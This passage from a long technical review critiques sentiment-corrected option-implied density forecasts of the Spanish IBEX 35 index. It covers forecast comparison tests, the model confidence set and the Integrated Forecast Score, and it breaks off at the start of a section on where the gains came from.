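$$\theta_2 = 1 + (k_2-1)\,\frac{\alpha-0.95}{0.05},$$

and raising $k_2$ to the power $(\alpha-0.95)/0.05$ would fit equally well. At the 97.5th percentile, the two give 1.10 and 1.095 in the low setting, and 1.25 and 1.22 in the high one. Readers can't tell which formula Crisóstomo used, but it makes little difference.

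A more serious problem is that the printed formula for θ3 has the wrong sign. According to the text, very negative skewness is a sign of excessive fear, and a positive θ3 corrects it. But the formula for skewness below −1.5 is $k_3(\text{Skew}+1.5)$, which is always negative and would move still more probability into the left tail. In the worked month, the tail correction would raise the chance of a 20% fall from 0.75% to 0.83% instead of lowering it to 0.67%. The formula for skewness above +1.5 also has the wrong sign.

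One result suggests that the calculations used the right sign. Share prices fell steeply in September 2001 after the attacks in the United States, and Crisóstomo reports that this outcome became more extreme under the corrected Bates forecasts. A correction that made the left tail fatter would have made the fall less extreme. The evidence is weak, because the mean or spread correction may have caused the change instead.

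Crisóstomo defines $x$ as the future price of the asset, but the formulas for the mean and the tails make sense only if $x$ is a return, or the price divided by the futures price. If $x$ were the price, adding a θ1 of 0.0012 to an index of 10,000 would have almost no effect, and a θ3 of 1 would multiply the density by $e^{100}$ at 100 index points beyond the start of the right tail.

Even in those units, a positive θ3 causes a problem in the right tail, where dividing by the tail kernel multiplies the density by $e^{\theta_3 x}$. If the price is lognormal, its density falls more slowly than any exponential, so the product eventually grows without limit. Its integral is therefore infinite, and no rescaling can make it equal one. The other four densities have the same problem because their right tails are at least as fat.

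In practice, a forecaster can cut off the range of prices. For a lognormal density with a volatility of 20% and a θ3 of 1, the product is tiny until the index reaches about 15,000 times its futures price, far beyond where any computer calculation stops. The limit of five times the forward price that Zhuang used for a similar problem would be more than enough. Applying the exponential to log returns would also work for the lognormal density and would need no limit.

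### Whether the signals measure mistakes

A jump in implied volatility may be a correct response to increased risk. Shiraya, Yamakami and Yamazaki (2025) describe the VIX as a widely used predictor of how much the S&P 500 will move, and as an alternative to the often poor forecasts of models based on past prices.

θ1 corrects only the average return, which option buyers may misjudge even if they judge volatility well. But if investors overreact to bad news, the most obvious result is a density that is too wide. After a jump in volatility, the method does not adjust the spread unless trading volume also changes.

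Citing several papers, Crisóstomo calls implied volatility a "contrarian indicator" and says that high volatility predicts lower returns. In that case the forecaster should lower the mean after a jump in volatility, but the formula raises it. A contrarian would expect high returns after a panic, so Crisóstomo probably reversed the direction of the papers' finding.

The adjustment for risk aversion creates a bigger problem. With γ = 2, the premium removed from the density rises from 0.44% to 1.29% when volatility rises from 17% to 29%. That raises the mean by 0.85 points, about seven times the effect of the sentiment correction. If investors demand a steady reward for each unit of volatility, as in the earlier example, the premium should rise only to 0.76%. The forecast mean would then be about half a point too high even before θ1 raised it further.

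Trading volume is also an ambiguous signal. It can rise because investors are overconfident, selling in a panic or reacting to news. In a panic, the method may classify the same investors as too pessimistic because volatility has jumped and as overconfident because volume has risen. Widening the forecast could still improve it, since heavy trading often accompanies large price movements, but the improvement would not show that investors had been overconfident. Low volume is ambiguous too, since a ban on short selling would reduce trading, and the method could classify the drop as underconfidence and narrow the forecast.

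The percentile cutoffs also fix how often the triggers fire. Even in a market where investors never made mistakes, about 10% of monthly changes in volatility and volume would fall outside the 5th and 95th percentiles, or about 25 of 254 months for each signal. The number of corrections is therefore not evidence of how often investors are wrong.

Other work on option prices gives the skewness signal some support. Félix, Kräussl and Stork (2017) linked the overweighting of rare events to the higher moments of the risk-neutral density, including skewness, and Han linked skewness to bearish sentiment. Neither result justifies thresholds of exactly ±1.5. Skewness in the Spanish data averages −0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.77, so the fear threshold is 0.7 standard deviations below the average, while the exuberance threshold is 3.2 above it. Crisóstomo chose symmetric thresholds knowing that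 they would detect fear more often, in line with earlier evidence that investors overpay for crash protection.

That bias is not universal. In a study of oil prices, Brown, Çakır Melek and colleagues (2023) found more outcomes in the left tail than their forecasts predicted, and concluded that investors underestimate the risk of very low prices and insure too little against it. The finding may not apply to share investors, but it is a reason to test the direction of the tail correction in each market.

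Skewness is also hard to measure because it depends on cubed returns, and therefore on the options furthest from the current price. Adding a 1% chance of a 30% fall to a normal density with a spread of 6% changes its skewness from 0 to about −0.8. On days when the exchange quotes few options with low strikes, the calculation may miss such a risk. The number of quotes varies widely between dates in the Spanish data, which could affect whether the signal fires.

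The correction can also remove the effect of crash fear from a density that never included it. Crisóstomo calculates one θ3 for each date from all the option prices and applies it to every density, but expensive crash puts don't affect the left tail of the lognormal density. On a date with a skewness of −2.5, the method still lowers that density's crash probability, which is probably already too low.

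Crisóstomo has good reasons for accepting imperfect signals. The signals are available on the day of the forecast, whereas surveys and indices such as Baker and Wurgler's may come out monthly or with a delay. Implied volatility and skewness come from the same options as the density, so all three reflect the same information. Volume is less forward-looking than Crisóstomo suggests, since it covers trades from the previous 20 days.

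The triggers also follow from evidence that prices depart most from fundamentals when sentiment is high, because more noise traders enter the market. The triggers may not correct steady biases. If investors always overpay for crash insurance by the same amount, skewness may stay near its average of about −1 and never reach the trigger. A higher γ would remove part of such a bias, so not correcting it through the triggers at least reduces the risk of correcting it twice.

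Unlike the estimates of Barone-Adesi and colleagues, the method doesn't use a separate real-world density, so errors in one can't be mistaken for sentiment. But the forecaster has to assume what each signal means and how large the correction should be.

The formulas use no outcomes, but hindsight could still have influenced their design. An economist writing in 2020 knew how markets had behaved since 1995 when choosing the signals, the 5% and 95% limits, the threshold of 1.5 and the sizes of the corrections. Using two settings tests one of these choices, while data from another market or later years would test all of them.

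Forecasters could also estimate some of these numbers instead of choosing them. *Beyond Forward-Looking* (Peng and Shi, 2025) uses S&P 500 option data to estimate how strongly investors overweight or underweight the tails at each date, and includes the result in the pricing kernel. Portfolios based on the adjusted distributions performed better, especially in crises. Estimating the tail weighting removes the need for a fixed skewness threshold, but misjudged probabilities and a strong dislike of losses can look the same in option prices.

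## Comparing many models over a long sample

Even a plausible correction for sentiment has to be tested against outcomes to establish whether it improves a forecast. Crisóstomo has 254 months of outcomes for the Spanish index, but even 21 years of data can leave the ranking of forecasting models in doubt, because the models differ much less from each other than outcomes differ from one month to the next.

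### What a fair comparison needs

Each forecast should use only information available on its own date. Suppose an analyst fits a three-parameter correction to a whole sample of outcomes and then scores the corrected forecasts on the same outcomes. The total log score will rise by about 1.5 points on average even if the forecasts needed no correction, because the parameters fit random variation in the sample. On new data, the correction would lower the score by about as much.

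The forecast periods should not overlap. Two one-month forecasts made on consecutive days share 21 of their 22 trading days, so a crash would count against both. *Financial density forecasts* avoids this by making one forecast for each monthly option expiry. A shorter horizon would have required extrapolation, because no options expired sooner, and a longer one would have left fewer separate periods.

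All the models should be tested on the same dates. When volatility doubles, the expected monthly log score of even a perfect normal forecast falls by 0.69. The best model in *Financial density forecasts* beat the simplest by only 0.12 a month, so a model tested on slightly calmer months could easily appear better than it is. CRPS has a similar problem if it is measured in index points, because Spanish index futures ranged from 1,882 to 15,945.5 points between 1990 and 2016. An error of 200 points is 10.6% of the lowest price and 1.3% of the highest, which is why the study measures CRPS in returns.

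### Testing whether two forecasts are equally accurate

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. Amisano and Giacomini (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, developed a version for density forecasts that uses log scores. The evaluator first subtracts one forecast's log score from the other's in each month:

$$d_t = \log f_{A,t}(x_t) - \log f_{B,t}(x_t).$$

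The test statistic compares the average difference $\bar d$ with how much the differences vary:

$$AG = \frac{\sqrt{n}\;\bar d}{s_d},$$

where $n$ is the number of months and $s_d$ the standard deviation of the differences. If the forecasts are equally accurate, the statistic follows approximately a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. A lead of 10 log points over 254 months, for example, is an average of 0.039 a month. If $s_d$ is 0.3, the statistic is 2.1. If $s_d$ is 0.6, it is 1.05, and the same lead could easily be luck.

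How much the differences vary depends on how similar the forecasts are. The log score of a correct normal forecast has a monthly standard deviation of 0.71. The table shows how large a lead one such forecast would need over another, across 254 months, for a statistic of 2.

| Correlation between the two forecasts' scores | Standard deviation of the difference | Lead needed (log points) |
|---|---|---|
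| 0 | 1.00 | 31.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 10.1 |
| 0.98 | 0.14 | 4.5 |

The first row also shows what an evaluator would lose by testing the two models on different dates, which would make their scores almost unrelated.

Shackleton and colleagues' forecasts of the S&P 500 include both extremes. At a two-week horizon, adding price jumps to the risk-neutral Heston model raised its log score by only 4.4 points over 351 forecasts, but the two versions were so alike that the statistic reached 1.99. At a one-day horizon, the best model based on past returns beat one of the option-based models by 36.9 points over 3,520 forecasts, but the statistic was only 1.94.

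The test needs adjusting in several situations. If forecasts overlap, consecutive differences are correlated and the ordinary formula makes the result look too certain. The Newey–West adjustment multiplies the variance of the average difference by

$$1 + 2\sum_{\tau=1}^{h-1}\frac{h-\tau}{h}\,\hat\rho_\tau,$$

where $h$ is the horizon in days and $\hat\rho_\tau$ the correlation between differences $\tau$ days apart. Take daily one-month forecasts, with $h$ at 22, and compare the true distribution with one whose mean is slightly too high. The correlation then falls in a straight line from one to zero over 22 days, and the adjustment makes the standard error 3.8 times as large. The correct figure is 4.7, so the statistic is still about 22% too high. The declining weights keep the estimated variance positive. Without them, it can come out negative, which Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017),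 in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found to be frequent when the sample is small and forecasts look several steps ahead.

Comparison is also difficult when one model contains the other. The Bates model is the Heston model plus jumps, so if the jumps are unnecessary, both give nearly the same forecasts and the Diebold–Mariano statistic approaches zero divided by zero. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) addresses this by adding a random disturbance to both the numerator and the denominator.

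Amisano and Giacomini also let the evaluator give more weight to outcomes in one region, such as the left tail. This can reward forecasters for exaggerating the probability of outcomes in that region. If the score counts only outcomes in the left tail, a forecaster who doubles the probability of every crash gains 0.69 log points each time a crash occurs and loses nothing in other months.

### How long a sample has to be

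Take the earlier forecaster whose mean is 1 point too high when monthly returns have a spread of 5%. If the true mean is 0 and $x$ is the return in percent, the true distribution's monthly lead in log score is

$$d = \frac{(x-1)^2 - x^2}{50} = \frac{1-2x}{50}.$$

Its mean is the expected loss of 0.02 given earlier, and its standard deviation is 0.2. After 254 months, the expected statistic is √254 × 0.02/0.2, or about 1.6, which is not significant. It reaches 2 after 400 months, or about 33 years. The table also includes the two errors in spread discussed earlier.

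| Forecast error | Expected statistic after 254 months | Months until it reaches 2 | Approximate chance of a significant result after 254 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1 point too high | 1.6 | 400 | 36% |
| Spread of 4% instead of 5% | 2.3 | 187 | 64% |
| Spread of 6% instead of 5% | 2.2 | 214 | 59% |

Even after 400 months, the evaluator would detect the wrong mean only about half the time, because the actual statistic is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 785 months, or 65 years. Correcting for risk aversion or pessimism removes errors in the mean, so evidence for such corrections accumulates slowly.

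A higher test statistic doesn't necessarily mean a better correction, because a partial correction can be easier to detect than a complete one. If the original forecast's mean is 1 point too high, a perfect forecast would beat it by 5.1 log points over 254 months, and a forecast whose mean is half a point too high would beat it by 3.8. But the partly corrected forecast is closer to the original, so the monthly differences in score vary half as much, and the expected statistic is 2.4, compared with 1.6 for the perfect forecast.

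### The model confidence set

With 15 models there are 105 pairs to test. If all 15 are equally good, and their scores are equally variable and equally correlated, the chance that at least one pair differs "significantly" at the 5% level is about 82%. An analyst who picks the model with the best score and reports its p-value against a weak rival will therefore usually find a "significant" difference, even when the models are equally good.

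Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, solve this problem by asking which models could still be the best. Their method takes four steps:

1. Start with all the models.
2. Test whether all the remaining models are equally accurate. One version calculates a Diebold–Mariano statistic for every pair and takes the largest.
3. If the test rejects equality, remove the model with the worst result against any other, and return to step 2.
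4. When the test no longer rejects equality, stop. The surviving models are the model confidence set.

The largest of many statistics tends to be high even when the models are equally good, so the usual threshold of 1.96 is too low. Hansen and colleagues find the right threshold with a bootstrap, which draws many artificial samples from the actual scores and records how large the maximum becomes by chance. For 15 equally good models like those above, the threshold would be about 3.4. The forecaster whose mean is 1 point too high would need about 96 years of monthly outcomes before the expected statistic against the true distribution reached that threshold.

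Each model receives its own p-value, which is the highest p-value of any test up to the one that would remove it. This is an example from Hansen and colleagues:

| Order of removal | p-value of the test | Model's p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2nd | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3rd | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4th | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 5th | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 6th | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 7th | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 8th | 0.25 | 0.25 |

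At the 5% level, the method removes the first four models and stops at the fifth test. The sixth model stays in the set even though its own test has a p-value of 0.04, because the method has already stopped. A model's p-value is not the probability that it is the best. With a 5% level and a large sample, the set contains the best model, or all the best models if several tie, in at least 95% of samples.

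If the data contain little information, the set stays large. When Hansen and colleagues compared 25 equations for the US central bank's interest rate, using quarterly data from 1979 to 2006, they could rule out little except the equations that ignored the previous quarter's rate. They consider this an advantage, because a method that always selects one model hides how uncertain the choice is.

Niels Aka, a master's student, found a programming error in the 2011 paper when trying to replicate its simulations. *Corrigendum to "The Model Confidence Set"* (Hansen, Nason and Lunde, 2014) explains that some results came from a statistic that did not match the rule for removing models. It now recommends the version that uses the largest pairwise statistic, which the error did not affect.

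The set also gives no information about models outside the comparison. For example, *Neural Lévy SDE for State-Dependent Risk and Density Forecasting* (Wang and Rachev, 2025) uses a neural network to estimate the volatility of US shares and the frequency and size of their price jumps. It reports better calibration than GARCH and diffusion models, but it includes no option-implied forecasts, so its results don't show whether the network's forecasts contain information that option prices lack.

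### Why fifteen models don't give fifteen verdicts

Crisóstomo's 15 combinations all use the same option prices on each date and are scored against the same outcome a month later. If the index falls by 15% after option prices implied low volatility, all 15 score badly.

If $k$ results all have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they contain as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

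independent results. With 15 results and a correlation of 0.9, that is 1.1. Even with a correlation of 0.5, it is only 1.9. If a correction improved all 15 forecasts, it would be a mistake to treat this like 15 heads in a row.

All five option-implied densities in *Financial density forecasts* were too pessimistic on average. The means of their PIT values, converted to the normal scale of the Berkowitz test, ranged from 0.11 to 0.22, when they should be 0. These results mostly repeat one finding, that the Spanish index did better over those 21 years than option prices implied. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it would be if the models were independent, in which case five unbiased models would have a 1 in 16 chance of all erring on the same side. With 254 months, the standard error of each mean is 0.06, so the finding is fairly strong for the densities at the top of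 the range and weak for those at the bottom.

Comparing several horizons or several shares has the same limitation because the results are correlated. Months that are good for one-day forecasts tend to be good for one-week forecasts, and large companies' shares fall together in a crisis.

### S&P 500 forecasts from one day to twelve weeks

Shackleton and colleagues compared 13 methods from January 1991 to December 2004, using non-overlapping forecasts at seven horizons. Five methods were option-based forecasts corrected by recalibration or by estimated risk premiums, and two were uncorrected option-based forecasts. The other six were GARCH-type models of past returns. The best GARCH-type model used volatility measured from five-minute price changes, which gave 81 observations a day instead of one.

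The table shows how far, in log points, the best method of each kind beat the benchmark, a GARCH model of daily returns. Each mixture is a weighted average of an option-based density and a historical one, with weights that depend only on earlier results.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Best historical | Best option-based | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3,520 | **140.8** | 127.4 | 159.8 |
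| 1 week | 711 | 38.4 | **41.5** | 42.5 |
| 2 weeks | 351 | 18.5 | **27.8** | 28.0 |
| 4 weeks | 176 | 13.2 | **23.2** | 23.0 |
| 6 weeks | 115 | 17.6 | **20.3** | 20.2 |
| 8 weeks | 86 | 5.8 | **9.4** | 8.8 |
| 12 weeks | 58 | 7.4 | **9.8** | 9.5 |

At one day, historical forecasts did better than option-based ones. Recent five-minute returns are a good guide to tomorrow's volatility, and the one-day option forecasts had to extrapolate because Shackleton and colleagues used only options with at least eight days to expiry. Mixtures of the two did better than either source alone at this horizon, and 13 of 14 tests between a mixture and one of its components were significant. Option-based forecasts did best at two and four weeks, where all five corrected versions beat every historical model. At longer horizons, adding historical information to a corrected option forecast never improved it significantly.

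Correcting the option-implied densities improved forecasts at both short and long horizons. At one day, recalibration raised the Heston model's score from 2.4 points below the benchmark to 127.4 above it. At four weeks, a correction for risk premiums raised the score from 16.0 points above the benchmark to 23.2 above it. The gains per forecast were almost the same, at 0.037 and 0.041 log points, but the total gain was smaller at four weeks because that sample has a twentieth as many forecasts. After correction, the version of the model with price jumps was no better than the one without.

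The ranking of individual models is much less certain. A different option-based method was best at each of the one-day, one-week, two-week and four-week horizons. At one week, the best method was significantly better than only two of its nine main rivals, both uncorrected densities. At two and four weeks, the best method at each horizon was significantly better than four rivals.

Shackleton and colleagues also calculate the probability that each method is the correct one, assuming that one of them is. A method's probability is proportional to $e^{L}$, where $L$ is its total log score. For one-day forecasts, the winning historical model has a probability of 99.2%, although it led the runner-up by only 4.9 points and the test statistic for that lead was 0.74. The two results differ because the probabilities depend on the assumption that one method is exactly right. If all the methods are approximations,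 a lead of 4.9 points over 3,520 days is weak evidence of which will do better in future.

### Forecasts for individual shares

Fan, Taylor and Sandri (2017), in *Density forecast comparisons for stock prices*, applied similar methods to 17 companies in the Dow Jones index from 2003 to 2012. They built densities from the Black–Scholes model, the Heston model and a regression on past five-minute volatility, and scored each before and after recalibration. The horizons were one day, one week, two weeks and one month.

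The recalibrated Black–Scholes density had the best log score in 59 of the 68 combinations of company and horizon. Unlike in the index results, option prices beat five-minute returns even at one day, and the simplest option model beat the more sophisticated one. Fan and colleagues attribute the simplest model's advantage to thin trading in options far from the current share price. They had 44 option prices a day for IBM, compared with an average of 115 for the S&P 500 in the earlier study. With fewer prices, a flexible model is more likely to fit the errors in them.

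The 68 combinations are far from independent, and the wins were often narrow. No method was ever significantly better than recalibrated Black–Scholes, but its statistic for IBM at one day was only 0.33 against the recalibrated regression and 0.99 against the recalibrated Heston model. At one month, it had no significant advantage over any of the other five methods.

The evidence for recalibration itself is stronger. Recalibration improved the log score for every company, method and horizon, and at the one-day horizon 124 of 153 comparisons between a recalibrated and an uncorrected density were significant. The average gains of 86 to 202 log points are inflated at the longer horizons because Fan and colleagues made a new forecast every day, so the forecast periods overlapped. At one month, a gain of 100 points is equivalent to about 4.5 points from forecasts of separate months.

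The choice of companies may also favour simple densities. All 17 were in the Dow at the end of 2012, so the sample leaves out AIG, Citigroup and General Motors, which the index dropped during the financial crisis. Their shares had the kind of extreme losses that a lognormal density handles worst.

### Fifteen forecasts of the Spanish index

In *Financial density forecasts*, Crisóstomo and Couso compared five densities from option prices with five models of past returns, each fitted once to six months and once to five years of data. They did not correct the option-implied densities for risk aversion. The table covers nine of the 15 forecasts. The benchmark, a lognormal density fitted to six months of returns, has an average CRPS of 3.74%.

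| Forecast | Log points above benchmark | Change in CRPS (percentage points) | Calibration tests passed, of 3 | Integrated Forecast Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance Gamma, options | 31.3 | −0.286 | 3 | 0.880 |
| GARCH with stronger effect of bad news, five years | 28.7 | −0.257 | 3 | 0.864 |
| Bates, options | 24.0 | −0.274 | 3 | 0.817 |
| Standard GARCH, five years | 26.3 | −0.260 | 3 | 0.812 |
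| Lognormal, options | 21.5 | −0.259 | 2 | 0.665 |
| Breeden–Litzenberger, options | 27.7 | −0.217 | 1 | 0.619 |
| Heston, options | 26.8 | −0.241 | 1 | 0.612 |
| Lognormal, five years | 7.3 | −0.214 | 2 | 0.476 |
| Lognormal, six months (benchmark) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.232 |

The clearest result is that fitting to five years of returns instead of six months improved both scores for all five historical models. The advantage of option prices is less clear. The five option-implied densities averaged 26.2 log points above the benchmark, compared with 18.8 for the five-year historical models, but the two best historical models did about as well as the option-implied ones.

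*Financial density forecasts* does not test whether the differences between the models' scores could be due to chance. The Variance Gamma model led the best GARCH model by 2.5 log points. Even if their monthly scores had a correlation of 0.98, a test statistic of 2 would require a lead about twice as large, and the scores of models that use different data are probably less correlated than that.

The rankings also changed between the two halves of the sample. The Heston model had the best log score up to 2006 and the sixth best from 2007 to 2016, while the Bates model rose from eighth to third. A five-year GARCH model with fat-tailed surprises fell from fourth to tenth. In the later period, this GARCH model had the lowest CRPS in all seven months when the index rose by more than 10%, but the highest in 34 of 42 months with returns between −5% and +1%. Its ranking therefore depends on how many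 extreme months a sample contains.

### The Integrated Forecast Score

Crisóstomo and Couso combine all these results in the Integrated Forecast Score (IFS), the last column of the table. It averages three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\text{IFS} = \frac{1}{3}\left[\,C + \Phi\!\left(\frac{L-\bar L}{s_L}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar R - R}{s_R}\right)\right].$$

$L$ is the model's total log score and $R$ its average CRPS. $\bar L$ and $\bar R$ are the averages across the 15 models, $s_L$ and $s_R$ the standard deviations, and $\Phi$ the normal cumulative distribution function. $C$ measures calibration. A model gets 0.25 for each of the three tests it passes and up to 0.25 more for its p-values, scaled between those of the worst and best models.

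The Variance Gamma model passed all three tests and got 0.117 for its p-values, so $C$ is 0.867. Its log score was 1.37 standard deviations above the average, which gives 0.914, and its CRPS gives 0.859. The average of $C$ and these two values is 0.880.

The score is not proper, because a forecaster can gain by being dishonest. Near the middle of the ranking, passing one more test is worth as much as 7 log points. Suppose the largest gap in the KS test is just above the threshold because too few outcomes fell below the forecasts' medians. In each of the next five months, the forecaster could deliberately report a mean half a standard deviation too high. This would put about one more outcome below the median and lower the total log score by about 0.6 points. With 254 forecasts, one outcome changes the gap by 0.4 percentage points, which can be enough to pass.

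Some models were close to the 5% threshold. The five-year GARCH model with fat-tailed surprises passed the KS test with a p-value of 5.19%. If the p-value had been 4.99%, the model's IFS would have dropped from 0.558 to 0.474 and its rank from eighth to tenth, with almost no change in the forecasts.

P-values also don't measure forecast quality. If a forecast is calibrated, its p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so one calibrated forecast can get 10% and another 90%. If the three tests were independent, two calibrated forecasts would typically differ by about 0.06 in $C$ by chance, which is the gap between the Variance Gamma model and the best GARCH model, the model with the highest $C$ of all. If a forecast has a real flaw, its p-value tends to fall as the sample grows, even if the flaw stays the same.

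The IFS also counts some errors more than once. Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, point out that the Berkowitz test is equivalent to a measure based on the log score. A downward-biased forecast, such as the Breeden–Litzenberger density, loses points on its log score and CRPS and again on the Berkowitz and KS tests.

Finally, a model's IFS depends on which other models are in the comparison, because adding or removing a model changes the average and standard deviation for all the others. Crisóstomo and Couso justify the use of $\Phi$ by noting that each total adds up 254 monthly results, which should make it approximately normal. This describes how one model's total would vary between samples. It doesn't mean that the totals of 15 models in one sample follow a normal distribution.

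Removing the five models fitted to six months of returns changes the ranking of the others, although their forecasts and $C$ values stay the same. The poor models had stretched the scale, so without them differences in CRPS count for much more. The Breeden–Litzenberger density drops from 0.619 to 0.448 and the Heston model from 0.612 to 0.498, which reverses their order. Their log scores, their CRPS values and the result of a Diebold–Mariano test between them would not change.

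## What the correction gained across fifteen forecasts

Crisóstomo tested the correction on options on the IBEX 35, the main Spanish share index, from November 1995 to December 2016. Each of the 15 combinations of density and γ has an uncorrected version and two corrected ones, one for the low setting and one for the high. Crisóstomo scored all 45 versions against the same 254 monthly outcomes. A corrected version had the best overall score in all 15 cases, and Crisóstomo calls the results "striking".

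### When the signals fired

The three signals fired 86 times in 72 different months, so 182 of the 254 forecasts are identical with and without the correction.

| Correction | Months | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 32 | 20 for pessimism, 12 for optimism |
| Spread | 15 | 8 for underconfidence, 7 for overconfidence |
| Tails | 39 | 37 for fear of a crash, 2 for exuberance |

The corrections came in clusters. The four years from December 2005 to November 2009, around the global financial crisis, make up 19% of the sample but contain 34% of the corrections. The period from December 1996 to April 1999, when the dot-com bubble was forming, makes up 11% of the sample but contains 19% of the corrections. Crisóstomo argues that this clustering validates the method, because investors are widely thought to have behaved irrationally in both periods.

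The timing of the corrections is weaker evidence of investor mistakes than it seems, because a volatility signal triggers more corrections in turbulent markets whether or not investors are wrong. The direction of the corrections also fits the dot-com bubble poorly. More than a third of the mean corrections fell between June 1997 and April 1999, and most of those responded to sharp rises in volatility. They therefore implied that investors were too pessimistic while the bubble was inflating. Crisóstomo takes this to mean that investors were wary of rising prices, but Félix and colleagues found the opposite sentiment in US stock options during those years.

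Among the other signals, sharp falls in trading volume produced scattered corrections for underconfidence from 2011 to 2014, and jumps in volume produced a short run of corrections for overconfidence in 1996. Both corrections for exuberance came before the financial crisis began, and every later tail correction was for fear. The correlations between the three signals were low, from 0.06 to 0.13. The signals may capture different sides of sentiment, but unrelated noise would also give correlations this low.

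### Scores before and after

The table gives the total log score over 254 months, the average CRPS in percentage points, and the change in each after the correction. A rise in the log score or a fall in CRPS is an improvement.

| Density | γ | Log score | Low setting | High setting | CRPS | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0 | −1815.19 | +0.76 | +0.44 | 3.480 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
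| Heston | 0 | −1817.36 | +1.27 | +1.29 | 3.498 | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Bates | 0 | −1819.50 | +1.02 | +0.91 | 3.455 | −0.010 | −0.004 |
| Variance Gamma | 0 | −1812.85 | +0.85 | +0.51 | 3.452 | 0.000 | +0.007 |
| Breeden–Litzenberger | 0 | −1816.47 | +1.48 | +0.14 | 3.523 | −0.028 | −0.017 |
| Lognormal | 2 | −1813.73 | +1.12 | +1.01 | 3.435 | −0.010 | −0.009 |
| Heston | 2 | −1816.21 | +1.36 | +1.61 | 3.473 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
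| Bates | 2 | −1819.13 | +1.14 | +1.29 | 3.430 | −0.010 | −0.004 |
| Variance Gamma | 2 | −1811.41 | +0.86 | +0.77 | 3.440 | −0.005 | −0.006 |
| Breeden–Litzenberger | 2 | −1810.54 | +0.74 | −0.22 | 3.410 | −0.002 | +0.002 |
| Lognormal | 4 | −1817.13 | +1.75 | +1.81 | 3.489 | −0.027 | −0.026 |
| Heston | 4 | −1820.78 | +1.74 | +2.17 | 3.581 | −0.022 | −0.030 |
| Bates | 4 | −1823.44 | +1.48 | +1.82 | 3.503 | −0.025 | −0.017 |
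| Variance Gamma | 4 | −1814.51 | +1.05 | +1.09 | 3.494 | −0.008 | −0.004 |
| Breeden–Litzenberger | 4 | −1810.15 | +0.24 | −0.04 | 3.421 | −0.001 | +0.001 |

The log score rose in 28 of 30 cases, by an average of 1.05 points over the whole sample. CRPS fell in 27 of 30, by an average of about 0.01 percentage points, or roughly 0.3% of its level near 3.5.

The Integrated Forecast Score, a 0-to-1 measure that combines log score, CRPS and calibration tests, rose in 29 of 30 cases, by an average of 0.05. The exception was the risk-neutral Variance Gamma forecast with the high setting. The scale exaggerates small differences when the forecasts are close together, which makes an increase of 0.05 sound more substantial than 0.3%. In *Financial density forecasts*, which includes some poor historical models, a log point near the middle of the ranking added about 0.012 to the score. Here a log point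 adds about 0.035, because all the forecasts come from the same option prices and their log scores differ much less. The average gain in log score therefore accounts for most of the 0.05, and the small fall in CRPS can explain the rest.

The calibration tests show very little gain from the correction. Before the correction, 18 of the 45 tests (three for each forecast) rejected calibration at the 5% level. The same 18 rejected it after the correction, in either setting. The p-values rose by an average of 0.011 for the Berkowitz test, 0.034 for the Jarque–Bera test and 0.021 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Crisóstomo reports improvements in at least three quarters of cases for each test, but these counts include p-values that stayed the same to three decimal places, which make up 12 of the 24 "improvements" for the Jarque–Bera test.

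In contrast, raising γ from 0 to 2 reduced the number of failed tests from seven to three. The lognormal, Heston and Bates forecasts still failed the Jarque–Bera test, as they did after the sentiment correction.

### How much a gain of one log point means

A gain of 1.05 log points means that the corrected forecast gave the 254 outcomes together a probability density about 2.9 times ($e^{1.05}$) as high as the original did. Someone who began by considering the two forecasts equally probable would now give the corrected one a probability of about 74%. The gain averages 0.015 points over each of the 72 corrected months, so the density at the actual outcome was about 1.5% higher on average.

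The choice of option model matters far more than the correction. The best and worst uncorrected forecasts are 13.3 log points apart. With a γ of 2, the low setting improves the Bates forecast by 1.14 points but leaves it 7.5 points behind the uncorrected Breeden–Litzenberger forecast.

Raising γ from 0 to 2, the standard adjustment, improves the log score by 2.1 points on average. That average depends heavily on the Breeden–Litzenberger density, which gains 5.9. The other four gain an average of 1.1, about as much as they gain from the sentiment correction. On CRPS, however, raising γ gains 0.044 points, more than four times as much as the sentiment correction.

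The reported scores also show how little 21 years of data can establish about γ itself. For a lognormal density, changing γ changes the total log score by exactly

$$L(\gamma) - L(0) = \gamma A - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 B,$$

where $A$ adds up the gaps between each month's log return and its risk-neutral mean, and $B$ adds up the forecast variances. The lognormal forecast gains 1.46 points at a γ of 2 and loses 1.94 at a γ of 4, both compared with zero, which gives $A$ = 1.945 and $B$ = 1.215. The best γ is $A/B$, or 1.6. Its standard error is $1/\sqrt{B}$, or 0.9, if the forecast variances are right. The data are therefore compatible with any γ from about −0.2 to 3.4. If this sample can't rule out that investors were indifferent to risk, it is unlikely to settle a finer question about their mistakes.

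The correction also helps weak forecasts more than strong ones. Across the 15 forecasts, the average gain has a correlation of about −0.8 with the uncorrected log score. The two strongest, the Breeden–Litzenberger forecasts with a γ of 2 and 4, gain 0.74 and 0.24 points in the low setting and lose slightly in the high one. A forecaster who switched from the best uncorrected forecast to the best corrected one would gain only 0.35 points. Crisóstomo suggests that sentiment effects can be especially useful for correcting misspecified densities. But an error in investors' beliefs should be present in the prices whichever model the forecaster uses. Since the gain nearly disappears for the best model, the gains for the others may come partly from correcting flaws in those models.

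### Where the gain probably came from

The paper reports only the combined effect of the three corrections. The formulas make it possible to estimate how much each could have contributed.

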